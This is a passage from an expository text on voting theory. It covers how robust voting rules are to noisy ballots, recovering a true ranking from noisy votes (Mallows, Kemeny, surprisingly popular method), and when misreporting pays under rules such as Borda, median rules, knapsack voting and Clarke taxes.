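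They prove that if the number of voters *n* is large enough, a group much smaller than √*n* almost never has the power to change the result after the noise. This is because random changes to *n* ballots typically move the totals apart by on the order of √*n* votes. In a tied election with a million voters, this would be hundreds of votes or more, so a dozen further mistakes would rarely change the result.

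Noise doesn't remove every problem. With a million copies of each of the nine participants, plurality elects A, although B beats both A and C head to head by large margins. Small random changes to the ballots don't change these results. Flanigan and colleagues show that failures to elect a Condorcet winner persist despite such noise under plurality, Borda and every other scoring rule, because they occur across whole regions of similar profiles.

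Even ties can require a very large number of voters before noise reliably breaks them. Under the Mallows model, Flanigan and colleagues prove that noise almost always breaks ties under plurality once the number of voters *n* is well above *m*⁵/*φ*, and under Borda once *n* is well above *m*⁶/*φ*. Under veto, this takes at least on the order of 1/*φ*^(*m* − 2) voters. With six alternatives, halving *φ* doubles the bounds for plurality and Borda but multiplies the bound for veto by 16.

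Veto does so badly because it ignores nearly all swaps, which means small errors rarely move it away from a tie. It was among the most robust rules against a single random swap for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 voters all rank X and Y in the top two of six places, and *φ* is 1/10. Nobody ranks either one last, so they tie. Noise can break the tie only by moving one of them to the bottom of a ballot, and there is at least a 90% chance that this happens on none of the 1,000 ballots. One voter could then decide the election by putting X or Y last.

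### Committees and budgets

One swap can replace an entire committee under some rules, and a small example shows how. The Chamberlin–Courant rule gives each committee the Borda score of every voter's favourite member and picks the committee with the highest total. It aims to give as many voters as possible a representative they like. Suppose three voters are choosing two of four candidates:

- Voter 1: X, Y, A, B
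- Voter 2: A, X, B, Y
- Voter 3: B, Y, A, X

The winning committee is X and B, with 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points. If voter 1 swaps X and Y, that committee falls to 7 points, and Y and A win with 8. X worked well with B because voter 2 also found X acceptable. Y is acceptable to voter 3 instead, so its best partner is A. Bredereck and colleagues suspect that such large changes are unavoidable under rules designed for diversity or proportionality. Under the rule that picks the candidates with the highest Borda scores, one swap changes at most one seat. In Bredereck and colleagues' simulations, this rule also needed the most random swaps, on average, before the committee changed at all.

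Bredereck and colleagues suggest that a funding agency could calculate the smallest number of swaps that would change its decision, and consult more experts if that number is too low. The difficulty of this calculation depends on the voting rule. Faliszewski and colleagues study approval ballots. They show that when the seats go to the candidates with the most approvals, a computer can quickly find the smallest number of added or removed approvals that changes the committee. It can also quickly compute the exact probability that a given number of random additions changes nothing. If each voter has a single point that is split among the candidates they approve, the smallest number is still easy to find, but the probability is hard to compute. Under the proportional rules that Faliszewski and colleagues study, even finding the smallest number is computationally hard.

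Budgets raise the same difficulty, so the study of participatory budgeting by Boehmer and colleagues relies mostly on random sampling. They found no connection between robustness and the number of voters or projects, even though independent errors cancel out better in a larger group. A city therefore can't assume that high turnout makes its result robust.

The method of equal shares often leaves money unspent, as it did with €20,000 in the earlier example of ten residents. A city then needs a second procedure to spend the rest, which is another source of fragility. Boehmer and colleagues compared several such procedures on one version of equal shares and found that their robustness differed considerably.

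## Can many noisy answers still recover the right result?

So far, a mistake has meant an answer that doesn't match the participant's own preference, but people can also be mistaken about facts. If a group has to say which of two bridges is safer, one answer is correct, and each person's vote is noisy evidence of it. The organiser wants to use the votes to find the correct answer rather than a compromise between tastes.

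### When a majority knows more than its members

The oldest result of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) states it for two alternatives that are equally likely to be correct. If voters decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as more people vote. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

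The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, with a shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

In the last column, all the voters follow the same news. One time in five the news is misleading, and each voter is then right only 40% of the time. Otherwise each is right 65% of the time, so their average accuracy is still 60%. But when the news is misleading, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong, and adding more voters cannot fix this.

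Correlated errors are hard to avoid in practice. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka call it unrealistic to assume independent votes when voters belong to a social network, because contact with each other makes their votes more alike.

### The most likely true ranking

With more than two alternatives, we need a noise model, which gives the probability of each possible ballot for each possible truth. The Mallows model, which supplied the random swaps in the simulated elections, also describes a voter who compares every pair of alternatives, gets each comparison right with probability *p* > 1/2, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, show that the probability of submitting the ranking *σ* when the true ranking is *σ*\* is then

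Pr(*σ* | *σ*\*) = *φ*^*d*(*σ*, *σ*\*) / *Z*, with *φ* = (1 − *p*)/*p*,

where *d* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three alternatives and *p* = 2/3, a voter submits the true ranking 38% of the time and its exact reverse 5% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model from the kidney studies uses scores instead. If *x* and *y* have scores *s*(*x*) and *s*(*y*), a voter prefers *x* with probability

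1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)))).

A voter picks the better of two alternatives 73% of the time if their scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. The Mallows model has no such scores, so it can't represent whether an alternative is slightly or far ahead of the next one in the ranking.

Given a noise model, a natural way to aggregate ballots is to choose the truth that makes them most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. Under the Mallows model with independent voters, the probability of the whole profile is the product of the individual probabilities:

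*φ*^(*d*(*σ*₁, *σ*) + … + *d*(*σ*ₙ, *σ*)) / *Z*ⁿ.

Since *φ* is less than 1, this is largest when the sum in the exponent is smallest. The best estimate is therefore the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, which is the one the Kemeny rule chooses. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates, and Young solved it for any number two centuries later.

For the nine participants, the Kemeny ranking is B, C, A, with 11 disagreements, and the runner-up is B, A, C, with 12. If *p* = 2/3 and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, each extra disagreement halves a ranking's probability. B, C, A then has a 51% chance of being the true ranking, and B has a 76% chance of being the best alternative. An organiser who published only the ranking wouldn't show that it is nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

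### What kind of error does each rule suit?

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) work backwards from a familiar voting rule, looking for a noise model under which the rule's result is the one most likely to be correct.

Every scoring rule, such as plurality or Borda, picks the alternative most likely to be the best under some model of noisy voting. In one such model, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2^*s*, where *s* is the number of points the ballot gives to the truly best alternative. Multiplying these probabilities over all ballots gives a value proportional to 2 to the power of that alternative's total score, so the alternative with the highest score is the most likely to be the best.

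The construction shows the assumption about voters' mistakes behind each rule. With three alternatives, Borda suits voters who put the best alternative first 57% of the time, second 29% and last 14%. Plurality suits voters who put it first half the time and are otherwise equally likely to put it second or last. The plurality pattern seems odd, since someone who narrowly misjudges the best alternative would usually put it second.

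The nine participants' ballots support different conclusions under each model:

| Assumed noise | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, *p* = 2/3 | 14% | **76%** | 10% |
| Noise that suits Borda | 10% | **80%** | 10% |
| Noise that suits plurality | **57%** | 14% | 29% |

Some rules do not always choose the most likely correct winner under any noise model in which voters make errors independently and with the same probabilities. Under such a model, if *a* is the most likely winner given each of two groups of ballots, it must also be the most likely winner given both groups together, because the probabilities multiply. Single transferable vote violates this. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, six voters in one group rank the candidates *b*, *a*, *c*, four rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and three rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. The rule eliminates *c*, and *a* beats *b* by 7 to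 6. In the other group, *b* and *c* switch roles, and *a* wins again. But when the groups are pooled, *a* has eight first places and its rivals have nine each, so *a* is eliminated first.

Bucklin, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs fail similar tests. Single transferable vote passes if the aim is to estimate the whole ranking instead of the winner. These tests assume that voters' errors are independent, which is rarely true, so failing one is a weak reason to reject a rule. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that every rule has a suitable noise model if errors can depend on one another in arbitrary ways, because one can then assume that voters never produce a profile on which the rule is wrong.

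### Choosing a rule without knowing the noise

The organiser usually doesn't know what kind of errors people make, and more ballots may not help if the rule doesn't suit them. Suppose X is truly the best of three alternatives, and a large electorate votes in one of these two ways:

- 45% rank Y, X, Z, 35% rank X, Z, Y, and 20% rank Z, X, Y. Perhaps Y is famous. Plurality elects Y and Borda elects X.
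- 55% rank X, Y, Z and 45% rank Y, Z, X. Plurality elects X and Borda elects Y.

X wins every head-to-head vote in both cases, which suggests looking at rules that follow head-to-head majorities. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah study rules that must return a ranking whenever each of its pairwise comparisons matches the view of a majority of voters. Kemeny, Copeland and ranked pairs are all such rules, so Copeland can recover the truth reliably even though it is never the maximum likelihood estimate for independent votes.

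Under the Mallows model, the number of votes that head-to-head rules need grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, and no rule can do fundamentally better. Borda needs at most a polynomial number, and plurality needs an exponential number. With 20 alternatives and *φ* = 1/2, about 120 votes are enough for a head-to-head rule to recover the whole ranking at least 75% of the time, while plurality needs more than 87,000. The 19th-best alternative comes first on only about one ballot in 524,000, so first-place votes give very little evidence for ranking it above the 20th. Plurality does much better if the organiser only wants the winner, because the best alternative comes first on half of all ballots and the second-best on a quarter.

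Caragiannis and colleagues then drop the Mallows formula and require only that rankings become less likely the farther they are from the truth. Given enough votes, the head-to-head rules recover the true ranking under every such model, whether distance means the number of reversed pairs, the total number of places that alternatives move, or the largest move by any one alternative. A second family of rules, based on the alternatives' positions on the ballots, has the same guarantee.

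The guarantee covers a wide range of errors, but only if the true ranking is always the single most likely ballot. It gives no protection if most voters believe the same false story. It also assumes an unlimited number of votes, so it can't be used to work out how many an organiser should collect.

Procaccia, Shah and Zick, in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, replace random errors with adversarial ones. They work out how far the final ranking can be from the truth in the worst case, given how accurate the ballots are on average. They report that their approach produced significantly more accurate rankings on real data than the alternatives.

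### Approvals, committees and the size of a ballot

Approval ballots can also be noisy estimates of a correct answer, such as which five of 20 applicants are the strongest. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise*, look for rules that recover the true committee when voters are more likely to cast ballots closer to it, under many definitions of closeness. Among rules that add up points from each ballot, only one succeeds under every definition. It elects the committee that appears most often as a complete ballot. Electing the candidates with the most approvals succeeds under a somewhat narrower range of definitions, and the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant is the least robust. But for four standard measures of distance, every non-trivial rule of this type recovers the true committee given enough ballots.

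The most robust rule in this sense may be a poor choice in practice. Suppose each voter judges each of 20 applicants correctly with probability 60%. Only about one ballot in 27,000 would then match the true committee exactly, so with a few hundred voters, the matches the rule counts would mostly be coincidences. But about 60% of voters would approve each strong applicant and about 40% each weak one, a difference that is easy to detect with a few hundred voters.

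Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, find that counting approvals is generally the right way to identify the best alternative when everyone must approve the same number. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, prove that recovering a full ranking from such ballots takes exponentially many votes, however many alternatives each voter must approve. Varying that number at random reduces the votes needed to a polynomial number, because ballots of different sizes separate different parts of the ranking.

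When people can choose how many alternatives to approve, the number they choose is informative. Someone who hears a recording and ticks only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more about its language than someone who also ticks Persian and Turkish. Allouche and colleagues turn this into weights. If a voter judges each of *m* alternatives correctly with probability *p*, and only one is the right answer, the expected number of approvals is

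(*m* − 1) − (*m* − 2)*p*.

The organiser can therefore estimate *p* from the number of approvals on a ballot and weight the ballot by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With six alternatives, two approvals give an estimate of *p* = 0.75 and a weight of 1.1. Three approvals give *p* = 0.5 and a weight of zero. Four give a negative weight, so the ballot counts against every alternative it approves.

Allouche and colleagues tested this on existing data in which people labelled images of animals, textures and languages. Smaller ballots were indeed more reliable, in that an alternative picked at random from one was more likely to be correct. The weights clearly improved accuracy for animals and languages but not for textures. A simpler rule, which splits one point equally among the approved alternatives, was slightly better than ordinary approval voting on all three. They warn that the method may fail if ignorant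 voters are overconfident while experts hedge, or if people tick a single answer when they don't know which is correct.

### Comparisons or numerical scores?

Comparisons can be more accurate than scores when annotators use the scale differently. Suppose response X deserves a 6 and response Y a 5. Annotators' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each judgement of a response adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, both normally distributed. If 25 annotators rate X and another 25 rate Y, X gets the higher average 94% of the time. If 25 annotators compare the two, each annotator's leniency cancels out, and the majority picks X 99.8% of the time.

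If everyone were equally lenient, ratings would have the advantage, because they also record how much better X seems. With five ratings of each response, X would come out ahead 94% of the time, against 91% with five comparisons. If each person rates both responses, subtracting one rating from the other removes that person's leniency but keeps the size of the gap. These figures assume that people judge equally well in both formats, which an organiser would have to test.

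### Predicting what others will say

All these methods work poorly when most people are wrong about the same thing. One solution is to ask people for their own answer and to have them predict how others will answer. The surprisingly popular method, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced in 2017, picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

Suppose 65% of a group think that São Paulo is the capital of Brazil and expect 85% of people to agree. The other 35% know that it isn't and that the mistake is common, so they expect 75% to say "yes". The average prediction is 81.5% for "yes" and 18.5% for "no". The actual share for "no" is 35%, well above the prediction, so the method picks "no".

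*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) extended this to long rankings and tested it with 432 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The tasks were to order 36 countries by population, 36 films by box-office earnings and 36 paintings by auction price. Each question showed only five items, and participants named the top one, approved a few or ranked all five. In most formats, they also predicted the group's answers.

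The rankings that used predictions were significantly closer to the truth than Copeland rankings that used only the votes. The better of two versions, which corrected the answers for each set of five before combining them, also outperformed the other standard rules tested. The improvement was especially large for paintings, where few people have the relevant knowledge. Hosseini and colleagues estimate that fewer than 20% of participants were experts. In the better version, approving two items and predicting which two items others would approve worked about as well as ranking all the items twice.

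An organiser might not get such good results, because the researchers used the true ranking to choose sets of items six places apart. Wider gaps generally made recovery easier in their tests, and someone who doesn't know the true ranking can't space the items this way. Predictions also take extra effort, and some of the improvement may come from collecting more information per person. The method depends on informed people knowing that others are misinformed, so it could fail if they assume everyone knows what they know.

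### When people are unsure of their own ranking

Participants may also be uncertain about their own tastes, for example because they know little about the candidates. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah propose asking them "how likely is it that you prefer x to y?" and choosing the ranking with the fewest expected disagreements. They prove that these pairwise probabilities are enough to determine that ranking. The Kemeny rule still applies, with sums of probabilities replacing numbers of voters.

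Suppose two people are each 55% likely to prefer Y to X, and a third is certain to prefer X. An ordinary vote, which counts only each person's more likely preference, elects Y by 2 to 1. Adding up the probabilities instead gives 1.9 for X and 1.1 for Y, so X is the better choice.

Ignoring people's uncertainty can triple the expected disagreement in the worst case. In simulations that added uncertainty to real rankings, the increase was at most about 1%. This figure is low partly because it includes disagreement that no ranking could avoid. When Procaccia and Shah subtracted a minimum amount of disagreement for each pair, the method that ignores uncertainty was often far worse than the best ranking. But the uncertainty in these simulations was artificial, so we don't know how large the loss would be with real people. Taking uncertainty into account gives more influence to people who report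 certainty, whether or not they have thought harder.

### Noise or disagreement?

Searching for a true ranking may be misguided if no such ranking exists. A resident who prefers a library to a swimming pool isn't mistaken. Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish voting as a compromise between individual tastes from voting as an estimate of how good the candidates really are, and they adopt the second view only for their analysis.

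The choice of voting rule doesn't settle which view is right. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) reviews a theorem that a rule maximises total utility for some way of assigning utilities to ballots if and only if it is the maximum likelihood estimate for some noise model. Borda count, for example, can therefore be interpreted either as adding up voters' tastes or as estimating a fact from their noisy judgements.

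Treating differences in taste as errors can badly misrepresent people. In an earlier example, 52 voters ranked ten candidates in one order and 48 ranked them in the reverse order. The average ballot disagrees with the larger camp's ranking on 21.6 of the 45 pairs of candidates, close to the 22.5 expected from a random ballot. Fitting a Mallows model to these ballots would therefore suggest that the voters answer almost at random, although all 100 may be certain of their views. The Kemeny ranking is the larger camp's order, the exact reverse of what the other 48 voters want.

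Asking the same people again can help separate noise from disagreement. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 between two alternatives. If everyone has the same underlying view and reports it correctly 60% of the time, a person's two answers will match 52% of the time. If the group is instead made up of two camps with settled views, a person's two answers will nearly always match. In the kidney studies, people mostly gave their usual answer even on divisive questions, so a near-even split there would mainly reflect stable differences between people.

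A stable answer can still be mistaken. Someone who believes that São Paulo is the capital of Brazil will probably say so each time they are asked. Organisers can give everyone the same relevant facts before asking again. If the two sides move closer together, at least some of their disagreement was probably about facts. If they don't, the two sides may value different things or may not trust the information.

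The pattern of answers across questions can also help distinguish independent errors, which scatter ballots around one ranking, from camps, which produce clusters around several. In the example with 100 voters, a model with two central rankings would fit every ballot perfectly, but the group would still need a way to choose between the two rankings.

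## When does it pay to misreport, and can a rule prevent it?

People who misreport on purpose choose the false answer that helps them most, whereas honest mistakes can go in any direction. Whether any false answer helps depends on the rule and on what everyone else reports.

There are nine participants. Four support A and rate A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0. Three support C and rate them at 0, 1 and 10. The other two support B and rate them at 0, 10 and 9. The table shows where people with the same preferences can get a better result by misreporting together.

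| Rule | Honest winner | Misreport that pays | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | Both B supporters name C | C beats A by 5 to 4 |
| Rating sums | C | A's four supporters raise B from 1 to 10 | B beats C by 63 to 48 |
| Approve everything above 5 | C | A's four supporters also approve B | B beats C by 6 to 5 |
| Single transferable vote | C | Two A supporters put B first | B beats C by 6 to 3 |
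| Approve the top two | B | None | – |
| Borda | B | None | – |

Under plurality, B's supporters give up on a favourite who can't win and vote for whichever of the two leaders they prefer. Under rating sums, A's supporters already give A the most points and C the fewest, so all they can do is exaggerate how much they like B. This makes B, whom they rate 1, win instead of C, whom they rate 0. It takes three of them to change the result, so each has to expect at least two others to join in.

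A's supporters can tick B on an approval ballot without misreporting, because they do prefer B to C. A voter who sees more than two levels of quality among the options has several honest approval ballots, and choosing between them is a strategic decision.

Nobody can gain by misreporting under Borda here, but in other cases someone can. Suppose two people rank four alternatives X, Y, Z, W and a third ranks them Y, X, Z, W. X wins by 8 points to 7. If the third person moves X to last place, X drops to 6 points and Y wins. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences tried the rule and gave it up because of this weakness. Borda, who was a member, replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men."

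### Why no ordinary rule is immune

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite, two years later, proved that every reasonable rule has such openings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one winner from three or more alternatives without using chance, and that let people hold any ranking. As Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state it, at least one of these is true of any such rule:

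- one fixed person's favourite always wins
- some alternative can never win
- somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

The proof in the lecture notes shows that any strategyproof rule under which every alternative can win must make one person a dictator. Suppose one voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from X to Y. The old ballot must then rank X above Y, and the new one must rank Y above X. Otherwise, a voter whose true preferences matched one of these ballots would gain by submitting the other. So if X wins in one profile, Y can't win in another unless somebody has changed the order of X and Y.

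A group of voters is blocking if no alternative can win when the whole group ranks some other alternative above it. The whole electorate is blocking. The notes also show that if the voters split into two groups, exactly one of the two is blocking.

The crucial step is that if two groups are both blocking, so are the people who belong to both. Suppose they aren't. Everyone else must then be blocking. Now let the voters rank X, Y and Z above all other alternatives, in these orders:

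| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both groups | X, Y, Z |
| In group 1 only | Z, X, Y |
| In group 2 only | Y, Z, X |
| In neither group | Z, Y, X |

All of group 1 ranks X above Y, so Y can't win. All of group 2 ranks Y above Z, so Z can't win. Everyone outside the overlap ranks Z above X, so X can't win. The remaining alternatives can't win because everyone ranks them below these three. The rule would then have no winner, which is impossible.

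Suppose the smallest blocking group has at least two members, and pick one of them. Either that person is blocking alone, or everyone else together is. In the second case, the original group without that person is also blocking. Either way, there is a smaller blocking group, which is a contradiction. The smallest blocking group is therefore a single person, and nothing that this person ranks below their favourite can ever win.

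With only two alternatives, majority rule is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the alternative that the voter likes less.

Gibbard's version of the theorem doesn't depend on the type of ballot, so an organiser can't escape it by redesigning the ballot. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes that it also covers systems in which voters grade the candidates. But the theorem guarantees only that some profile of preferences gives somebody a reason to misreport, not that such profiles are common.

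### Drawing lots

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance, and these rules need a new definition of strategyproofness. Someone who ranks A, B, C might value them at 3, 2 and 0, and so prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. With values of 3, 1 and 0, the same person would prefer the coin toss. Theorists therefore usually require honest reporting to maximise a person's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking.

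Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every rule that meets this requirement chooses at random among simple rules. Under each simple rule, either only one person's ballot can affect the result or only two alternatives can win.

Under the random dictator rule, an organiser draws one ballot at random and elects that person's favourite. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's ballot matters only if it decides the result alone. An organiser could also draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them. For the nine participants, drawing a ballot gives an average total rating of 39.8 and drawing a pair gives 34, compared with 48 for electing C.

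If the rule must also never elect an alternative that everyone ranks below some other one, then with three or more alternatives the only option left is to draw a voter at random and elect that voter's favorite. When voters rank alternatives by distance, this guarantees an expected total distance of at most three times the minimum. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that another lottery guarantees a factor of 2.1248, slightly better than Shah's rule.

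A strategyproof rule can't match that in a large electorate. If all voters are located exactly at the same candidate, any chance of electing someone else makes the ratio infinite. This rules out all of Gibbard's mixtures except those that pick a voter at random and elect that voter's first choice. In this model, requiring strategyproofness therefore raises the best achievable worst-case ratio from about 2.12 to 3.

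### Taking the median

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that people may hold any ranking of the alternatives. If the alternatives lie on a line, as tax rates do, people's preferences may be single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal point and likes alternatives less the farther they are from it on either side.

Suppose five people want to set a number between 0 and 100, and their ideals are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90. If the rule takes the mean and everyone reports their ideal, the result is 38. The person who wants 40 can get exactly that by reporting 50. The others can exaggerate too, and if everyone keeps adjusting until nobody can gain by changing their report, three people report 0 and two report 100. The mean is then 40, close to the honest result, although nobody has reported their ideal.

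The median of the honest reports is 30. The person who wants 40 can't raise it, because any report above 30 leaves the middle value where it is, and a report below 30 can only lower it. Likewise, people who want less than 30 can't lower it. If a misreport moves the median at all, it moves it away from what that person wants. Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of people, the median also beats every other alternative in a head-to-head vote.

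The nine participants happen to have single-peaked rankings if we place B between A and C. Their favourites in order are A, A, A, A, B, B, C, C, C, and the fifth of these is B. An organiser could therefore collect plurality ballots and elect the median favourite, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, so this rule elects B even though B has the lowest total rating.

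The guarantee doesn't hold if people's preferences don't fit the line. Conitzer and Walsh point out that declaring other ballots invalid wouldn't help, because it would only force some people to misreport. The lecture notes cite evidence that group discussion sometimes makes preferences single-peaked, so discussion is a more promising way for organisers to meet the condition.

### Budgets and charges

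Medians don't carry over directly to budgets. If three people want to divide €100 as 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60, the median for each item is €20, and €40 is left over. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, solve this by treating every euro for every project as a separate item. Someone who wants to give a project €4 supports its first four euros, and the rule funds the euros with the most support until the budget runs out. Here is their example with a budget of 10, using invented project names:

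| | Park | Roads | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Result | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Goel and colleagues prove that knapsack voting, in which each person submits a budget within the spending limit, is strategyproof if a person's loss is the sum of the differences between the amount each project receives and the amount they wanted it to receive. Under that condition, a person can never gain by replacing a euro they want spent with one they don't on their ballot.

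Lying can help when the assumption fails. Suppose person 1 reports 5, 4 and 1 instead, and ties go to the park. The result becomes 4, 4 and 2. Its total difference from person 1's ideal is still 2, so under the assumption person 1 gains nothing by lying. But person 1 does gain if they care more about the park than about the roads. Few people in the polls by Amster and colleagues fitted the assumption. For a broader class of utilities, Goel and colleagues prove only that people should still support the projects they like among those that would win without their vote.

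Groups can also gain by misreporting when the assumption holds. In another example by Goel and colleagues, two of four voters want to spend the whole $2 budget on one project, and the other two have no projects in common. Those two win nothing if they vote honestly. If each replaces one of their own projects with one of the other's, they can win $1 each for projects they want, provided that ties go their way.

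Payments can also remove the incentive to misreport, because everyone prefers to pay less. Suppose the nine participants' ratings are values in euros. The organiser chooses the alternative with the highest total and charges each person the amount their report costs the others. Economists call this charge a Clarke tax. Without one of C's supporters, A would win by 40 to 38, so that supporter's report costs the others €2 and the supporter pays €2. Each B supporter pays €1, and A's supporters pay nothing. An A supporter could make A win by claiming to value it at €20, but would then pay €18 for something worth €10 to them.

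This makes honesty the best choice for each individual, but not for groups. If A's four supporters all raise B to €10, B wins and none of them pays, because B would still win if any one of them were left out. Charges also give more influence to people with more money, which would be hard to defend in a public vote.

### Is a good lie hard to find?

A voter who wants to misreport has to work out which ballot to cast. Conitzer and Walsh describe a quick method for plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin that works when the voter knows all the other ballots. The voter puts the alternative they want to elect first, then fills each later place with any remaining alternative that can go there without overtaking the first. If no alternative fits in a place, no ballot will elect the one they want. In the Borda example with three people, this method puts Y first and X last.

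The method fails for single transferable vote, because moving one alternative can change which others the rule eliminates. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a successful misreport under this rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Finding one under ranked pairs is also NP-hard.

The NP-hardness of finding a successful misreport protects an election less than it seems to, because it describes the hardest cases with many alternatives. With five alternatives, a voter has only 120 rankings to try. Leung, Lui and Pass (2014), in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, review later research that found opportunities to gain by misreporting to be relatively common and easy to compute for someone who knows the other ballots. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that even a random misreport by a random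 voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, generated 300 five-voter elections in which one particular voter could gain by misreporting. A random ballot from that voter succeeded more often under single transferable vote (30%) than under Borda (13%), even though single transferable vote is harder to manipulate in theory.

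Not knowing how others will vote may deter misreporting more than computational difficulty does. According to the lecture notes, under Borda with a fixed tie-break, any misreport that could help a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots could also hurt that voter. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for them to manipulate, and single transferable vote was comparatively hard. In public elections, voters can learn from opinion polls how others are likely to vote, which makes misreporting easier.

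### Does honesty pay in a large electorate?

A voter can have a reason to misreport even in a large election, where one ballot rarely decides the result. In an example by Leung and colleagues, a voter prefers C to A and A to B, and believes that every other voter is equally likely to name A or B. An honest vote for C would achieve nothing, but a vote for A would decide the election if the others were tied, which happens about 0.8% of the time with 10,000 voters.

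A voter's chance of deciding the election depends on what they believe about the other voters. If they are sure that each of the others will choose A with probability 51%, this chance shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows. If they think the probability could be anywhere from 49% to 53%, their chance of deciding the election shrinks only in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters.

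The impossibility result can still hold when voters' beliefs are restricted. McLennan studied rules that treat all voters alike and never elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below another. He showed that with three or more candidates, random dictatorship is the only one of these rules that makes honesty optimal for every voter who thinks of the others as independent draws from the same population.

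Leung and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people think in rounded probabilities, such as whole percentages. In one of their rules, a candidate wins outright if they lead by more than roughly √*n* first-place votes. Otherwise, the rule eliminates every candidate who trails the leader by more than that margin and counts again. In the example, the rule eliminates C and an honest vote for C goes to A, so the voter no longer needs to lie.

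A voter with rounded beliefs expects two candidates to have either equal or clearly different support, so in a large enough electorate they see almost no chance that their ballot will decide who is eliminated. A small incentive to lie could remain, so Leung and colleagues add a tiny chance of using a different rule that punishes lying. The protection depends heavily on the rounding, because someone who expects a candidate to be right at the √*n* margin could still have a reason to misreport.

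### Questions that reveal other people's answers

An organiser who questions people one at a time can save them effort, but the order of the questions can create new reasons to lie. *Vote Elicitation* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gives an example with three approval voters, here called Ida, Jon and Kim. Kim values X at 1, Y at 1/4 and Z at 0. An honest voter approves every option they value at 1/2 or more, so Kim would honestly approve only X. Kim knows that Ida will approve only X or only Z, and that Jon will approve only Z or both Y and Z, with all four combinations equally likely.

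If all three vote at once, Kim should be honest. Approving Y as well matters only if Jon approves Y and Z. Then, if Ida approves Z, Kim's extra approval turns a win for Z into a tie between Y and Z, and Kim gains 1/8 on average. If Ida approves X, the extra approval turns a win for X into a tie between X and Y, and Kim loses 3/8.

Now suppose the organiser wants to stop as soon as the winner is certain. They ask Ida first. If she approves X, they ask Kim next, and if she approves Z, they ask Jon next. If Kim is asked last, Kim can infer that Ida approved Z and that Jon approved Y and Z, since otherwise the vote would already be over. Kim can now approve Y without risk, and does so.

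Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the incentives are the same as in a simultaneous vote if people learn nothing except that it is their turn. This is hard to arrange, because even the time of day can suggest how many people have already answered. If the organiser asks each person several questions, the choice of question can also reveal something about other people's answers, unless it depends only on that person's own earlier answers.

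This restriction can make elicitation less efficient. The minimax regret method of Lu and Boutilier doesn't satisfy it, because it uses everyone's answers to choose the next question. Someone who knows the method could therefore learn about the others' answers from the organiser's questions.

### Do coarser ballots leave less room?

Voters have fewer ways to misreport on a plurality ballot than on a full ranking, but this doesn't settle how often misreporting helps them. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 216 possible profiles of rankings. If ties go to the alphabetically first alternative, at least one voter can gain by misreporting in 36 of these profiles under plurality and in 51 under Borda.

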